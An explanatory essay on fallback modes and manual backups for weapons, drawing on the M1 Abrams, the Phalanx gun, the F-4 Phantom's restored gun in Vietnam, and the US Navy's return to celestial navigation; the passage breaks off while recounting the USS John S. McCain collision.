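# Fallback Modes and Manual Backups for Autonomous Weapons

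## What is a fallback mode, and which weapon functions can have one?

A fallback mode is a simpler way of operating that a machine switches to when its main mode fails, or when its users can no longer trust it. A car that runs at reduced power after an engine sensor fails is in a fallback mode. Weapons have fallback modes too. When a tank turret loses power, the gunner can turn it with a hand crank.

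Fallbacks are harder to provide for weapons that find, choose and attack targets by themselves. A crank can replace a motor, but it is much less obvious what could replace software that distinguishes a tank from a tractor. Designers can build in a simpler mechanism that takes over when the software fails. They can also arrange for people to do the job, with the necessary equipment and training, in which case the fallback is a manual backup. Or they can provide no fallback and accept that the weapon will be useless, or worse, once the software fails.

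### Autonomous weapons and learned functions

Governments have argued about autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what the term means. The most useful definition available comes from the *Rolling text* (2025) of the United Nations group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), a draft that is not yet binding. It characterises such a system as a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". That is, once activated, the system carries out these steps on its own. A weapon still counts if a person set the target parameters beforehand, or if someone uses it only to destroy equipment and nobody dies.

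That definition does not require artificial intelligence. The Turkish news outlet Anews also points out, in an explainer on the UN talks, that some autonomous weapons use no AI and that many military drones are not autonomous, because a person flies them and picks the targets.

A second distinction, between learned and non-learned functions, matters more for fallback modes than the first. A learned function gets its behaviour from training on data. For example, engineers show a neural network thousands of labelled pictures of vehicles and adjust it until its labels match theirs, but nobody writes down the rule it ends up using. A non-learned function follows rules, equations or mechanisms that people wrote or built and can inspect, such as a timer, a radar threshold or the equation for the drop of a shell. One weapon can contain both kinds of function.

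The two tend to fail differently. When a motor burns out, the turret stops and the fault is obvious. A neural network can mistake a tractor for a tank while its hardware works perfectly, and give no warning. Anews notes the related worry that AI may make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain. The fallback is useful only if the monitor, the component that decides when control passes from the main mode to the fallback, can detect such errors. A function that kept learning in the field would be even harder to monitor, since the version in combat would no longer be the version that passed the tests. The GGE on LAWS would have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, and it names real-time machine learning as one way this might happen.

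### The steps of an attack

An attack is a chain of separate jobs, each of which can fail on its own, so it makes little sense to ask whether the weapon as a whole has a fallback. *M1 Tank Gunnery* (Meade, 1989) divides the job for tank crews into three steps: acquiring the target, engaging it, and assessing the result. A weapon that chooses its own targets needs a finer division. One example is an imaginary drone ordered to destroy armoured vehicles along a stretch of road.

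The weapon must first navigate to the road. If its main source of position data fails, it could estimate where it is from its speed and heading, or turn back.

The next function is detection, which means noticing that something is there. The usual fallback is another sensor. For example, the main sight on the American M1 tank has a thermal channel and a daylight channel, and when one fails, the gunner can use the other if light and visibility allow.

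Identification, or working out what a detected object is, is harder to back up than detection. Meade reports that gunners prefer the thermal channel for finding targets but switch to daylight to confirm what they are looking at, because thermal images lose the detail inside the silhouette. A sensor can therefore be a good backup for detection but a poor one for identification. Identification is even harder to back up when a learned function does it. Designers generally turn to learning because they could not write a good rule for the job, so a simple substitute, such as attacking anything of a certain size and heat, will be cruder in ways that get the wrong people killed. A crude rule can still work where the surroundings are simple, as they may be when a fast object is heading straight for a warship. On a road with farm traffic, the realistic fallback is to have a person check the image,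 or not to attack.

Then a person or a machine must decide to attack. In the fallback for this step, a human operator approves each shot, and the weapon holds fire without approval. The drone needs a working radio link for this, so the fallback is unavailable during lost link, which is the loss of the radio or cable connection between a weapon and its operator.

Aiming and firing are mostly matters of physics, so designers can replace a computed aim with a simpler sight, a powered drive with a handle, or an electrical trigger with a mechanical one. This step has a longer record of good fallbacks than any other.

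The last function is the abort, the ability to call off the attack. The GGE on LAWS would have states ensure that these weapons can be deactivated in a timely manner, or can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves, or both. Onboard mechanisms are the natural fallback for an outside command. For example, a timer can still disarm a drone that cannot receive an order to stop.

### Four kinds of fallback

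There are four possible fallbacks when a weapon function fails. The weapon can enter a safe state that limits harm, such as holding fire, landing or disarming. It can switch to a more basic automatic mode, in which a fixed rule or simpler calculation replaces the one that failed. People can operate the same weapon by hand, or the force can keep a separate, simpler weapon beside the complicated one.

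A separate weapon that is independent of the main one can often do only a smaller job. The M1 loader's machine gun is an example. It has iron sights and a purely mechanical trigger, and Meade describes how the loader estimates the range, lines up the sights, watches where the tracers land and corrects his aim. Almost nothing that disables the main gun's electronics would disable the machine gun, but it will not stop an enemy tank. *Fire Commands for the M1 Tank* (Kraemer, 1984), a set of training booklets for tank commanders, drilled them to fire armour-piercing shot at tanks and to keep the machine guns for targets such as troops and trucks.

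Engineers use "redundancy" to mean having more than one way to do the same task, and "diversity" to mean redundancy in which those ways differ in design. Diversity reduces the risk of a common-cause failure, in which a single event or flaw disables both the main mode and its backup. Two copies of the same neural network are redundant but hardly diverse, because both will misclassify the same images.

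Of the four, only the safe state is meant to stop harm rather than keep the weapon in the fight. (Outside the military, engineers call these two aims "fail-safe" and "fail-operational".) If the imaginary drone detects that its labels may be wrong, it can fly to an empty field, disarm and land. Its owners lose the drone, but nobody on the road is hurt. This fallback only has to trigger when it should, so it doesn't need to recognise any vehicles.

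A fallback mode that continues attacking must do everything the main mode does, including telling soldiers from civilians, with poorer tools. But holding fire can endanger the people the weapon is meant to protect. If a ship's gun stops firing as a missile comes in, that limits the harm the gun might do, but the missile still hits the ship. Whether a safe state is enough therefore depends on what happens to the people the weapon protects when it stops.

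### The M1 Abrams: a backup for aiming and firing

The crew of an M1 Abrams tank finds and chooses its targets, so the tank is not an autonomous weapon. But the aiming of its main gun is heavily automated, and public documents describe in unusual detail what still works at each stage of failure.

When everything works, the gunner puts the aiming mark on the middle of the target, measures the range with a laser and fires. A stabiliser holds the gun steady while the tank moves. As the gunner follows a moving target, a sensor measures how fast the turret turns, and the ballistic computer uses that speed to work out the lead, which is how far ahead of the target the gun must point. Kraemer calls this precision gunnery, in which the system automatically supplies a full ballistic solution. Gunnery is degraded when a component has failed and the system can no longer do this.

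SBWiki's *M1A1 (HA)*, a reference page for a tank simulator, describes the tank's three fire-control modes. In normal mode, the gun follows the stabilised sight. In emergency mode, the sight follows the gun, with no stabilisation or automatic lead. In manual mode, only the hand cranks move the gun. Meade writes that without the stabiliser, the crew can no longer fire on the move and the gunner must apply a standard lead to a moving target himself, and that manual mode also bypasses the ballistic computer.

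If the computer fails, the gunner switches to an auxiliary sight, which works without it and is marked with range lines. The crew must then find the range themselves. The commander can estimate it, or he can fire his heavy machine gun at a target within 1,800 metres and see where the bullets land. This works fairly well but shows the enemy where the tank is. If the tank is on a sideways slope, the gunner corrects for it by aiming one mil high and one mil uphill for every thousand metres of range. A mil is an angle that spans about a metre at a distance of a kilometre, so at 2,000 metres he aims about four metres above the target and four metres to the uphill side. If none of the electrical triggers work, he twists the handle of a small generator, up to four times, to make the current that fires the gun.

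The cranks and the generator are truly diverse backups because they need no power from the turret. This matters because electrical faults come in clusters. Meade thought it unlikely that the turret's power controls would fail while the ballistic computer kept running. If both the main sight and the auxiliary sight are out, no fallback remains, and he counted the tank's primary weapons as ineffective.

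Backups also take up training time. Meade listed every pattern of actions by which a tank crew could carry out an engagement, and found 4,068 in which the gunner fires. Only 66 of them, under 2 percent, involve no response to an equipment failure. This count of possible patterns doesn't measure how often tanks break down, but it does show how quickly a few fallbacks multiply what a crew has to know.

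The Army still has gunners use the hand controls in the Abrams live-fire accuracy test. According to the U.S. Army's *Training Circular 3-20.31-120 Gunnery* (2025), an article introducing the new Abrams gunnery manual, they make the final adjustment by hand, aiming at a panel 1,600 metres away, and fire with the twist-handle generator. Firing this way removes flinching and jerking, so the test measures the fire-control system rather than a new gunner's nerves. It has little to do with emergencies, and it's only partial practice for a real breakdown because the computer still works out the aim. Crews practise under degraded conditions separately, in the shoots before they qualify.

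### Phalanx: the same word for a different thing

Phalanx is a 20 mm gun with its own radars that defends warships at close range, chiefly against anti-ship missiles. General Dynamics' *Phalanx Close In Weapon System* (2024), the maker's sales brochure, describes it as the only deployed weapon of its type that can search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and assess the kill completely autonomously. These functions closely fit the UN characterisation. The gun dates from the late 1970s, well before ship defences used trained neural networks, so it is a good example of autonomy without machine learning.

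It has two main modes. In automatic mode, the computer program determines which object is a threat, fires at it and checks whether it has been destroyed. In manual mode, the program still finds the target, classes it as a threat and displays a recommendation to fire, but the operator fires the gun. The operator can also use an override to break off an engagement.

In manual mode on the Abrams, the crew does by hand what machinery normally does, whereas on Phalanx a person makes the final decision to attack and the machinery does everything else. If the Phalanx radar fails or the program evaluates a target incorrectly, the operator in manual mode has only a wrong recommendation to go on, or none. The gun mount is electric in both modes, and the system draws 70 kilowatts when it tracks a target, so a power cut would be a common-cause failure for both. Manual mode on Phalanx therefore provides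 a check on the decision to attack but no backup for detection, identification or aiming.

The check also takes time. A missile travelling at roughly the speed of sound covers a kilometre in about three seconds, and the operator's reaction uses up part of that time.

A second sensor can help with detection. The Block 1B version of the gun added an infrared camera. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the camera assists the radar against some anti-ship missiles and lets the gun engage surface craft and slow or hovering aircraft. Because the camera detects heat rather than radar echoes, a single trick or fault is less likely to defeat both sensors. However, the FAS description doesn't establish that the camera could replace the radar.

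The Abrams was easy to equip with hand cranks because a gunner was already sitting in the turret, and people knew how to aim a gun by hand before there were computers. An uncrewed drone has no gunner aboard, so a manual backup would need a radio link that still works, an operator who has kept in practice, and enough time for that operator to look and think. A simpler automatic mode might identify targets so badly that it would be better not to have it. Any backup also adds parts, training and a monitor that can itself fail, so designers have to judge when one is worth having.

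## Why were guns taken off missile-armed aircraft and ships, and what did restoring them achieve?

The gun on the F-4 Phantom II, the main American fighter of the Vietnam War, is the best-known case of a military dropping a simple weapon and then restoring it. The US Navy and Air Force bought the aircraft to fight other aircraft with guided missiles alone. The missiles did badly against North Vietnam's MiG fighters, and from 1967 the Air Force gave its Phantoms a gun. The usual explanation, given in Air & Space Forces Magazine, is that pilots without a gun found it hard to fight MiGs at close range. In Sandboxx's *More than missing guns*, John Chesire, who flew 197 combat missions in the Phantom, calls the missing gun "the biggest mistake on the F-4".

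Restoring the gun partly supports the argument for keeping a simple backup beside a complicated weapon. But the gun made a fairly small share of the kills, and the Navy's Phantoms improved without one.

### A fighter built to shoot bombers

The case against guns began with how widely fast fighters turn. *All the Missiles Work* (Fino, 2010), a fighter pilot's thesis on Air Force armament, describes a lesson that the service taught its officers in 1948. A fighter that meets a bomber head-on has to turn around to get behind it, and the pilot can stand only so much force in the turn. For a given force, the radius of the turn grows with the square of the speed, so doubling the speed makes the circle four times as wide. The lesson assumed a limit of four times the force of gravity and a bomber flying at 500 miles per hour. Under those assumptions, a propeller fighter might just manage a short burst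 at long range, but a fighter at 1,200 miles per hour would turn with a radius of 4.63 miles and come out about four miles behind the bomber, far out of gun range. A guided missile could hit from 10,000 feet away and steer itself on the way.

Removing guns was reasonable for fighting bombers. Through the 1950s both services expected to meet large Soviet bombers that flew high and straight, without escorts, because no escort fighter had the range. They tested their missiles mostly against targets that flew the same way. The Air Force took the guns off its interceptor versions of the F-86, F-89 and F-94 and left them off the new F-102A. Until guided missiles were ready, it relied partly on unguided rockets, with poor results. In 1956 two F-89s fired 208 rockets at a runaway target drone that threatened to crash on Los Angeles, and failed to bring it down. The drone ran out of fuel and crashed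 harmlessly, but the rockets started several brush fires.

The same thinking shaped the Phantom. In 1955 the Navy planned to arm it with cannon and rockets, supplemented by Sparrow, a radar-guided missile. Tests that August convinced the Navy's engineers that missiles were the better way to intercept an aircraft. Less than a year later Sparrow was the main weapon, and by 1957 the design no longer included a gun.

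Fino quotes four reasons from Glenn Bugos, a historian of the Phantom, for arming the aircraft with missiles instead of guns. Missiles weighed less than the guns they replaced, and they kept an expensive aircraft farther from the enemy. They also spared the crew the hard manoeuvring of a gun fight, because the crew only had to push a button in response to symbols on a screen. And because the missile and the aircraft worked together by radar, engineers could decide later how much of the guidance to put in each. Many Phantom crews supported the decision.

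When the Air Force bought its own version, the F-4C, it asked for seven changes, including softer tyres and a larger oxygen supply, but not a gun. Richard Catledge, then a colonel at the Pentagon, went to General William Momyer to argue for one. Catledge recalled that Momyer beat on his desk and told him, "There will be a gun in the F-4 over my dead body."

Little test evidence supported this confidence. The Air Force scheduled 46 Sparrow shots for its 1964 evaluation of the F-4C. Crews flew 17 of these missions and launched four missiles, and the scoring equipment failed all four times. Nobody launched a Sidewinder, the heat-seeking missile the aircraft also carried. The report nevertheless called the aircraft's air-to-air capability "somewhat apparent".

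### How the missiles did over Vietnam

MiGs were small, turned hard and often fought close to the ground. Sparrow and Sidewinder both struggled with this, for different reasons.

The Sparrow missile steers towards radar energy reflected off the target, so the crew had to keep their aircraft's radar locked onto a MiG until the missile hit. Near the ground, reflections from the terrain hid the target. The Sidewinder missile steers towards hot exhaust. The early version could detect the exhaust only from within a cone of about 30 degrees behind the target, and it failed if the attacking pilot launched it in a turn of more than 2 G (twice the force of gravity). A MiG pilot who knew that someone was behind him could usually turn to put the attacker outside the cone.

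Both missiles also had a minimum range of about 3,000 feet, to stop their fuses from going off beside the aircraft that launched them. An aircraft gun becomes useful at about that distance and more effective as the range shrinks. Without a gun, the Phantom had no weapon for a MiG directly ahead of it inside that range, even when its missiles worked.

Test reports had predicted that 71 percent of Sparrows and 68 percent of Sidewinders would hit. The table shows combat results that Fino reports.

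| Missile | Period | Firing attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 23 April to 11 May 1966 | 16 | 6% (one MiG) |
| Sidewinder (AIM-9B) | April and May 1966 | 21 | 28% |
| Falcon (AIM-4D) | Ten months from May 1967 | 49 | 10% (five MiGs) |
| "Dogfight" Sparrow (AIM-7E-2) | August 1968 to the end of the war | 281 | 12% (34 MiGs) |

The early samples are small, and one more hit would have doubled the first figure. But if the true success rate had been 71 percent, bad luck could not plausibly explain only one success in 16.

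Part of the trouble was unreliable equipment. Heat and humidity turned the compound that sealed the Phantom's electrical connectors into a sticky gum. Each aircraft had 600 connectors, and replacing them took about 2,000 man-hours. Crews made mistakes too. In the first two fights in which Air Force Phantoms shot down MiGs, they used 15 missiles to destroy four aircraft. Four of the 15 failed to launch properly, and crews fired another three outside the missiles' working limits. Some failures had no explanation. An Air Force team sent to investigate found that four Sparrows fired under ideal conditions in April 1966 had all missed.

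Even the one success in the table's first row was partly luck. The Phantom's pilot wanted to switch to a Sidewinder, but his locked seat harness kept him from reaching the selector in time, so he fired another Sparrow, which hit.

Duddy (2025), an Air Force staff historian, writes in *FLASHBACK* that the missiles performed well below standard from 1965 to 1973, and that the services' modest design changes during the war did little to help. He adds that work on a completely new missile, the AMRAAM, began only after the war.

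### Identifying targets by eye

Crews seldom got to use Sparrow's range, which was supposed to be its great advantage. They had to be sure that a target was hostile before they fired, and the Phantom had no reliable electronic way to tell, so someone usually had to identify the target by sight.

On 10 July 1965, for example, a flight of Phantoms picked up MiGs on radar at 33 miles. By the time the crews could recognise them by eye, they were too close to use Sparrows, and they shot two MiGs down with Sidewinders. Momyer, who later commanded the air war, complained that the visual identification rule kept crews from firing from three to five miles and that they missed many kills as a result. *Why America's Air-to-Air Kill Ratio Dropped So Much During the Vietnam War* (2025) adds that flying close enough to look gave the enemy pilots time to spot the Americans and react.

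There was a good reason for making pilots identify targets by eye, though. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *AFHF Member Authors* describes crews turning against long-range shots because they were often more dangerous to other Americans than to the enemy. Pilots told the *New York Times* in 1965 that they disliked the rule but preferred it to shooting down their own side. By 1972 a handful of Air Force Phantoms had Combat Tree, an electronic system that helped crews tell enemy aircraft from friendly ones.

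Identifying targets by eye worked as a manual backup, but it meant fighting at ranges where the missiles worked badly or not at all. A fallback for one step of an attack can therefore make the next step fail, and designers will miss this if they test each step separately.

### The gun pod of 1967

By mid-1966, reports from returning crews suggested that MiG pilots were using the half mile or so in front of a Phantom as a safe zone. *Red Baron I*, an Air Force study that Fino cites, later examined 29 fights between Phantoms and MiGs and concluded that the Phantoms could have fired a gun in 23 of them.

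That count covers only the opportunities that crews missed for lack of a gun, not the fights that crews with a gun might have started and lost. Kenneth Holcombe, who shot down one of the first two MiGs in July 1965, warned that a gun would get people into trouble by drawing them into low, slow turning fights, where the MiG was better. Another pilot who had shot down a MiG pointed out that crews already had enough trouble staying proficient with the weapons they had.

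The Air Force did have a gun pod that could hang under a Phantom, the SUU-16, but it was meant for attacking troops and vehicles. The pod was 16 feet long, weighed more than 1,700 pounds, and held a six-barrelled Vulcan cannon and 1,200 rounds. In trials in 1965, crews flew 67 missions with it against ground targets and only six against air targets, and they hit nothing on the first three of those six.

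The first gun pods reached Southeast Asia in April 1967 and went to the 366th Tactical Fighter Wing at Da Nang. Colonel Frederick "Boots" Blesse, who had shot down ten aircraft in Korea, had just arrived there and wanted to use the pods against MiGs. But the gun pod had to hang under the belly, where the Phantom normally carried its largest fuel tank. Crews couldn't make up the fuel with another tank under the right wing, because a radar-jamming pod hung there, at one of the few points with the right wiring. The Air Force had estimated that moving the jammer would take 1,200 to 1,400 man-hours per aircraft. The unit's mechanics did it in 26 by splicing into the circuits for nuclear weapons.

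Aiming was the other difficulty, because the F-4C had no sight that could calculate lead. A pilot who put the aiming dot on a turning MiG would shoot behind it. Blesse's crews worked out a rough rule, much as a tank gunner does when his ballistic computer fails. They moved the dot ahead of the MiG by about twice the lead that seemed necessary, opened fire, and slowly reduced the lead so that the MiG flew through the stream of shells. This wasted a lot of ammunition, but a few hits were enough.

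Blesse presented the plan to Momyer. Colonel Robin Olds, who commanded another Phantom wing, was also there and said he wanted nothing to do with it. Momyer was doubtful too, but he let Blesse go ahead.

On 14 May 1967, eight Phantoms from Da Nang escorted bombers to a target near Hanoi. One flight of four fired five missiles at MiGs, and all five failed. Two of the flight's pilots, Major James Hargrove and Captain James Craig, each destroyed a MiG-17 with a gun pod. Hargrove, who had never fired the pod at another aircraft, opened fire at about 2,000 feet and kept firing until the MiG exploded 300 feet in front of him. The other flight fired several missiles, one of which, a Sparrow, shot down a MiG.

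By early July the wing had used the gun in five fights and shot down four MiGs, a far better rate than any missile in the table achieved. But five fights is a tiny sample, and the comparison is biased toward the gun. A pilot can use a gun only once he is close behind his target, so the figure leaves out every attack that failed before that point. Surprise also helped. Hargrove thought his opponent turned away too late because he didn't know the Phantom had a gun.

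### The F-4E

In October 1966 the Pentagon announced that it would buy 99 F-4Es, a new model of the Phantom with a Vulcan cannon built into the nose. The first reached Southeast Asia in November 1968, just as the Rolling Thunder bombing campaign of 1965–68 ended, so they came too late for the air battles that had created the demand for the gun.

Heatblur's *F-4E Air to Air Kills*, a page in a flight-simulator manual, breaks down the 21 kills that the US Air Force credits to the F-4E. Crews made ten with Sparrows, five with Sidewinders, five with the gun, and one by outmanoeuvring a MiG without hitting it. A simulator manual is a weak source, but Fino, who used the Air Force's official list of victories, also counts five gun kills. Missiles therefore accounted for about 70 percent of the kills even on the F-4E, which had a built-in gun.

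The gun pods had done better, with ten MiGs and a share in an eleventh, probably more because of timing than quality, since they arrived when MiGs were plentiful. Together, pods and built-in guns account for 15½ of the Air Force's 137 kills in the war, or about 11 percent. Cannon fire from all types of aircraft accounts for 40. Most of the other 24½ were by the F-105, a fighter-bomber that had a gun from the start.

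These kill totals may understate the gun's value because they can't measure its deterrent effect. *Red Baron I* suggested that a gun could help without hitting anything if it made MiG pilots afraid to come close and kept them at a distance where the missiles could reach them.

### The Navy's Phantoms did without

The Navy is the natural comparison because it never put a built-in gun in its Phantoms. Hankins (2013), in *The Phantom Menace*, a history thesis on the F-4 in Vietnam, writes that by the end of Rolling Thunder the ratio of MiG to Phantom losses was nearly one to one, the worst result in American air combat. *Red Baron II*, an Air Force study, found a similar decline in the Air Force's figures, from three MiGs destroyed per aircraft lost early in the war to 0.85.

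The Navy concluded that its crews lacked training, and in 1969 it founded a fighter weapons school, better known as Topgun. The Air Force looked mainly for technical fixes, such as the F-4E. Hankins finds that when heavy air combat resumed in 1972, the Navy's training proved effective, while the Air Force's kill ratio got worse.

So the Phantom didn't need a gun to do better, and fitting one to some aircraft wasn't enough to turn the Air Force's results around. But the comparison can't show that the gun was useless, because the services differed in too many other ways.

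Many Air Force Phantoms in 1972 were older models without a built-in gun, so comparing the Air Force with the Navy does not isolate the effect of having a gun. The Navy had also developed a better Sidewinder missile, with a cooled seeker that followed a turning target more reliably. The Air Force insisted on designing its own version, which Fino judges significantly worse. The Navy also let both aircraft in a pair attack, whereas the Air Force expected wingmen mostly to protect their leader.

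Of the differences between the Navy and the Air Force, crew experience is the hardest to separate from the effect of Topgun. The Air Force sent crews home after 100 missions unless they volunteered for more, and replaced them with pilots, many of whom had never flown a fighter. Navy crews usually came back for a second or third cruise. Randy Cunningham, a Navy ace, said he had flown more than 200 practice dogfights before he first went into combat. At Da Nang he met an Air Force pilot who had just switched from transport aircraft and had flown 12 air combat training flights.

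The Navy also had a fighter with guns, the F-8 Crusader, which carried four cannon. By the end of the war it had destroyed more MiGs per engagement than any other American aircraft. The historian Marshall Michel, whom Fino cites, credits its pilots, who specialised in air combat and practised dogfighting constantly. But the record can't show how much the cannon contributed to its success.

In the last three months of the 1972 campaign, the Americans introduced a new ground radar system. Hankins judges that it improved results more than Topgun did, so part of the improvement came from neither training nor guns.

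Pilots needed training to use the gun. Olds later explained that only about a dozen men in his wing had ever learned aerial gunnery, and that he didn't want the young pilots going after MiG-17s with a weapon they couldn't use. Yet by July 1967 he was also saying that his wing could have done much better with guns earlier. Both views make sense, because a gun gave a trained pilot another way to win but put an untrained one in more danger.

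### What the gun pushed out

A Phantom that took the gun pod to Hanoi at first carried four missiles instead of eight. The jammer replaced two Sidewinders, and the fighter wing left off two Sparrows to save weight and drag. The aircraft also carried less fuel in external tanks, 740 gallons with the gun instead of 970 with the big belly tank.

The wing limited these drawbacks by giving guns only to the two leaders in each flight of four. Their wingmen kept the larger tank and all eight missiles, so each flight had both kinds of weapon. The wing later put the missing Sparrows back on the gun aircraft.

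Keeping the jammer was important because missiles and guns on the ground were a greater danger than MiGs, which accounted for only four of the 69 F-4Cs the Air Force lost in the first 18 months of combat. In 1965 the North Vietnamese brought down one aircraft for every 16 ground-launched missiles they fired, but by 1967, as jamming pods came into general use, it took them about 50. If the mechanics at Da Nang hadn't found a way to carry both pods, replacing the jammer with a gun could easily have led to more Phantom losses than it prevented.

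The F-4E's built-in gun left the aircraft's belly free but had to share the nose with the radar. McDonnell, the manufacturer, lengthened the nose and put the electronics on special mounts, because firing the gun shook the aircraft with jolts of up to 100 G. Gas from the muzzle sometimes put out the engines, and the company didn't test a proper fix until April 1970.

The gun may also have limited the choice of radar. Fly and Wire's *Guns and Slats*, an article by a flight-simulation hobbyist, claims that the F-4E's long, slim nose had no room for the AWG-10, the newer radar in the Navy's Phantoms. It describes the F-4E's actual radar, the AN/APQ-120, as a compromise with the gun. This is plausible, given how cramped the nose was, but the Air Force had wanted a more ambitious radar for the F-4E, one that could pick out low-flying MiGs against the ground. According to Fino, it cancelled that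 radar in January 1968 because the electronics of the time weren't good enough. The gun therefore at most narrowed the choice of a replacement.

### The Sidewinder comes back

The Air Force restored a second simple weapon, the Sidewinder missile, to the Phantom in the same period. A new model, the F-4D, had arrived in Thailand in May 1967 with the Air Force's own heat-seeking missile, the Falcon, in place of the Sidewinder.

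The Falcon exploded only if it hit the target. Its seeker had to be cold to work, and the missile carried enough coolant for two minutes. Once a pilot started the cooling he couldn't stop it, and if he didn't fire before the coolant ran out, the missile was useless until technicians serviced it on the ground. He could start the cooling early and hope for a target, or wait and try to remember the right sequence of switches in the middle of a dogfight. Olds, whose wing received the aircraft, thought the missile was worthless.

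Within three months the Air Force's Pacific command had decided to go back to the Sidewinder. The older missile was still available and crews knew how to use it, but the F-4D lacked the wiring for it, so the changeover was not finished until ten months after the Falcon arrived in combat. Because the two missiles did the same job on the same aircraft, it is easier to see that replacing the Sidewinder was a mistake.

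### Removals that nobody regretted

The Phantom's gun is famous because leaving it out caused problems in a war, and people documented them. When a military removes a weapon and nobody misses it, nobody campaigns to restore it, improvises a fix, or writes a thesis about it fifty years later. Stories of restored backups are therefore a biased sample. Working out how often removal is a mistake would require dividing the number of regretted removals by the number of all removals, and the stories provide only the first number.

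The Air Force's interceptors of the 1950s lost their guns for the same reasons as the Phantom, but they never met the Soviet bombers they were built to stop. There was little cause to regret the missing guns, but that doesn't show that leaving them out was right, because the decision was never tested. The Navy's Phantoms are better evidence, since they went through a war without a built-in gun and their crews' results improved anyway.

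The Air Force and Navy still disagree about whether a fighter needs an internal gun, as they did with the Phantom. Fino notes that the Air Force's version of the F-35, the current American stealth fighter, has one and the Navy's doesn't.

The National Interest's *Is the F-35 Really Just Another F-4 Phantom?* cites general estimates that modern short-range missiles hit 80 to 90 percent of the time. If this is right, much of the 1967 case for a gun no longer holds. But the 71 percent for Sparrow was a peacetime figure too. According to the same article, rules still normally require pilots to see the enemy before firing, so future fights may again begin closer than the designers would like. After the war even Momyer, who had fiercely opposed the gun, recommended that the Air Force buy a new one, along with a dogfight missile that would kill 70 to 80 percent of the time.

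### A separate weapon, not a simpler mode

The gun was a separate backup weapon, like the M1 loader's machine gun, rather than a simpler way of operating the missile. A Sparrow that failed had no more basic form of guidance to switch to, so the pilot attacked with the gun instead, which had a different range and required different flying. Phalanx, which can fire automatically, can play the same role on a warship that also carries missiles, so a separate backup weapon doesn't have to be manual.

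The way the missiles failed does carry over to autonomous weapons. Engineers had built and tested them for bombers that flew straight, but crews had to fire them at small fighters that turned. A learned function can go wrong in the same way if targets in battle look or behave differently from those in its training data. The gun was useful partly because it didn't share the missiles' weaknesses. It had no seeker to confuse, and in the F-4C it didn't need the radar.

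Failures can be harder to notice in autonomous weapons, so the comparison is weaker here. A pilot who watched a Sparrow missile drop off his aircraft and fall to the ground knew at once that he needed another weapon, but an operator gets no such sign when a neural network mislabels a target.

The gun also depended on someone in the cockpit to find a MiG, recognise it and aim, and an uncrewed aircraft has nobody aboard to do that. The Phantom's history is a fair argument for giving a trained crew a second, simpler weapon. It is much weaker evidence that a simple automatic mode could take over identification, because over Vietnam the usual backup for identification was the crew's own eyesight.

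## Why did the US Navy bring back celestial navigation, physical throttles and larger crews?

The US Navy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, replaced the levers on destroyers' bridges with touchscreens, and cut crews because computers were supposed to do part of their work. It later at least partly reversed all of these decisions. The Navy has found several times that buying equipment solves much less of the problem when the missing backup is mostly a human skill. The Air Force could put guns back on its Phantoms by buying them, although someone still had to teach the pilots to shoot. The Navy's reversals are a closer guide than the Phantom's gun to manual backups for autonomous weapons, because they concern people who must take over from a machine or keep control of one.

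### Navigating by the stars

A navigator can find a ship's position by measuring how high the sun or certain stars are above the horizon. This takes a sextant, an accurate clock and printed tables for calculating the position, a process called sight reduction. The method needs no satellites or electrical power, but it needs a clear sky, and the result may be off by a mile or two.

Midshipmen at the US Naval Academy learned celestial navigation for more than a century. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reports that this ended in 1998, a few years after the Global Positioning System (GPS) could locate a ship to within feet. The Navy's own account, *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), gives 2006. A letter from the Academy's superintendent, Vice Admiral John Ryan, in Proceedings' *Comment and Discussion* (1998) probably explains the difference. He denied that the Academy meant to drop the subject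 and said it would spend less time on sight reduction by hand but keep teaching the theory. The Academy therefore seems to have reduced the teaching in 1998 and ended it in 2006.

Ryan had good reasons for the change. Two review committees had recommended it, partly on the advice of officers commanding ships and fleets, and the hours saved would go to training on the electronic equipment that graduates would actually use.

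The Navy brought back celestial navigation mainly because it worried that an enemy could attack the computers and satellite signals its ships relied on, not because of an accident. Satellite jamming in Ukraine has since made that threat less hypothetical. *U.S. Navy Midshipmen Returning to the Sextant* (Laursen, 2015) quotes Lieutenant Commander Ryan Rogers of the Academy's navigation department, who told the Capital Gazette, "The problem is, there's no backup." Arneson thought ordinary causes, such as an electrical failure or a satellite malfunction, were more likely than a cyber attack.

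According to Yachting's *U.S. Navy celestial navigation*, the Navy restored the training for ships' navigators in 2011 and planned to extend it to enlisted sailors. The Naval Academy resumed teaching the subject in the summer of 2015, but spent only three hours on principles and theory, as part of a broader navigation course. Ocean Navigator objected that the syllabus left out the core work of celestial navigators. Outside the classroom, nearly 600 midshipmen a year encountered the subject on summer cruises, and the sailing team navigated by the stars in a race to Bermuda, switching off GPS once the boats were 50 miles offshore.

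Centuries of voyages show that celestial navigation works, but it is much less certain that a typical graduate could use it to bring a destroyer home. Arneson describes the lessons but no test of how accurately midshipmen could fix a ship's position afterwards. The race comes closest to such a test, but its crews were keen sailors who had prepared in a planetarium. Three hours of theory is enough to teach an officer what a sextant is for, but it seems unlikely to teach them to navigate with one.

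Even an occasional sextant reading could be useful while GPS is running, though. Captain Timothy Tisch, who taught navigation at the US Merchant Marine Academy, told Military Times that it is good practice to use one navigation system to check another (*Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*, 2015). A GPS receiver that picks up a false signal can show the wrong position without warning. A sextant reading would expose a large error, so celestial navigation can serve as a check on GPS as well as a fallback.

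### The collision of USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the crowded Singapore Strait when it turned left into the tanker's path. The collision killed ten sailors, injured 48 and did more than $100 million of damage to the destroyer, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

Sailors on the bridge used touchscreens to steer and to set propeller speed, and they could do either from more than one station. In the computer-assisted steering modes, a safeguard prevented them from accidentally transferring steering to another station. The crew was using backup manual mode, which lacked this safeguard. Naval Technology reports that the crew wanted more intuitive control of the ship.

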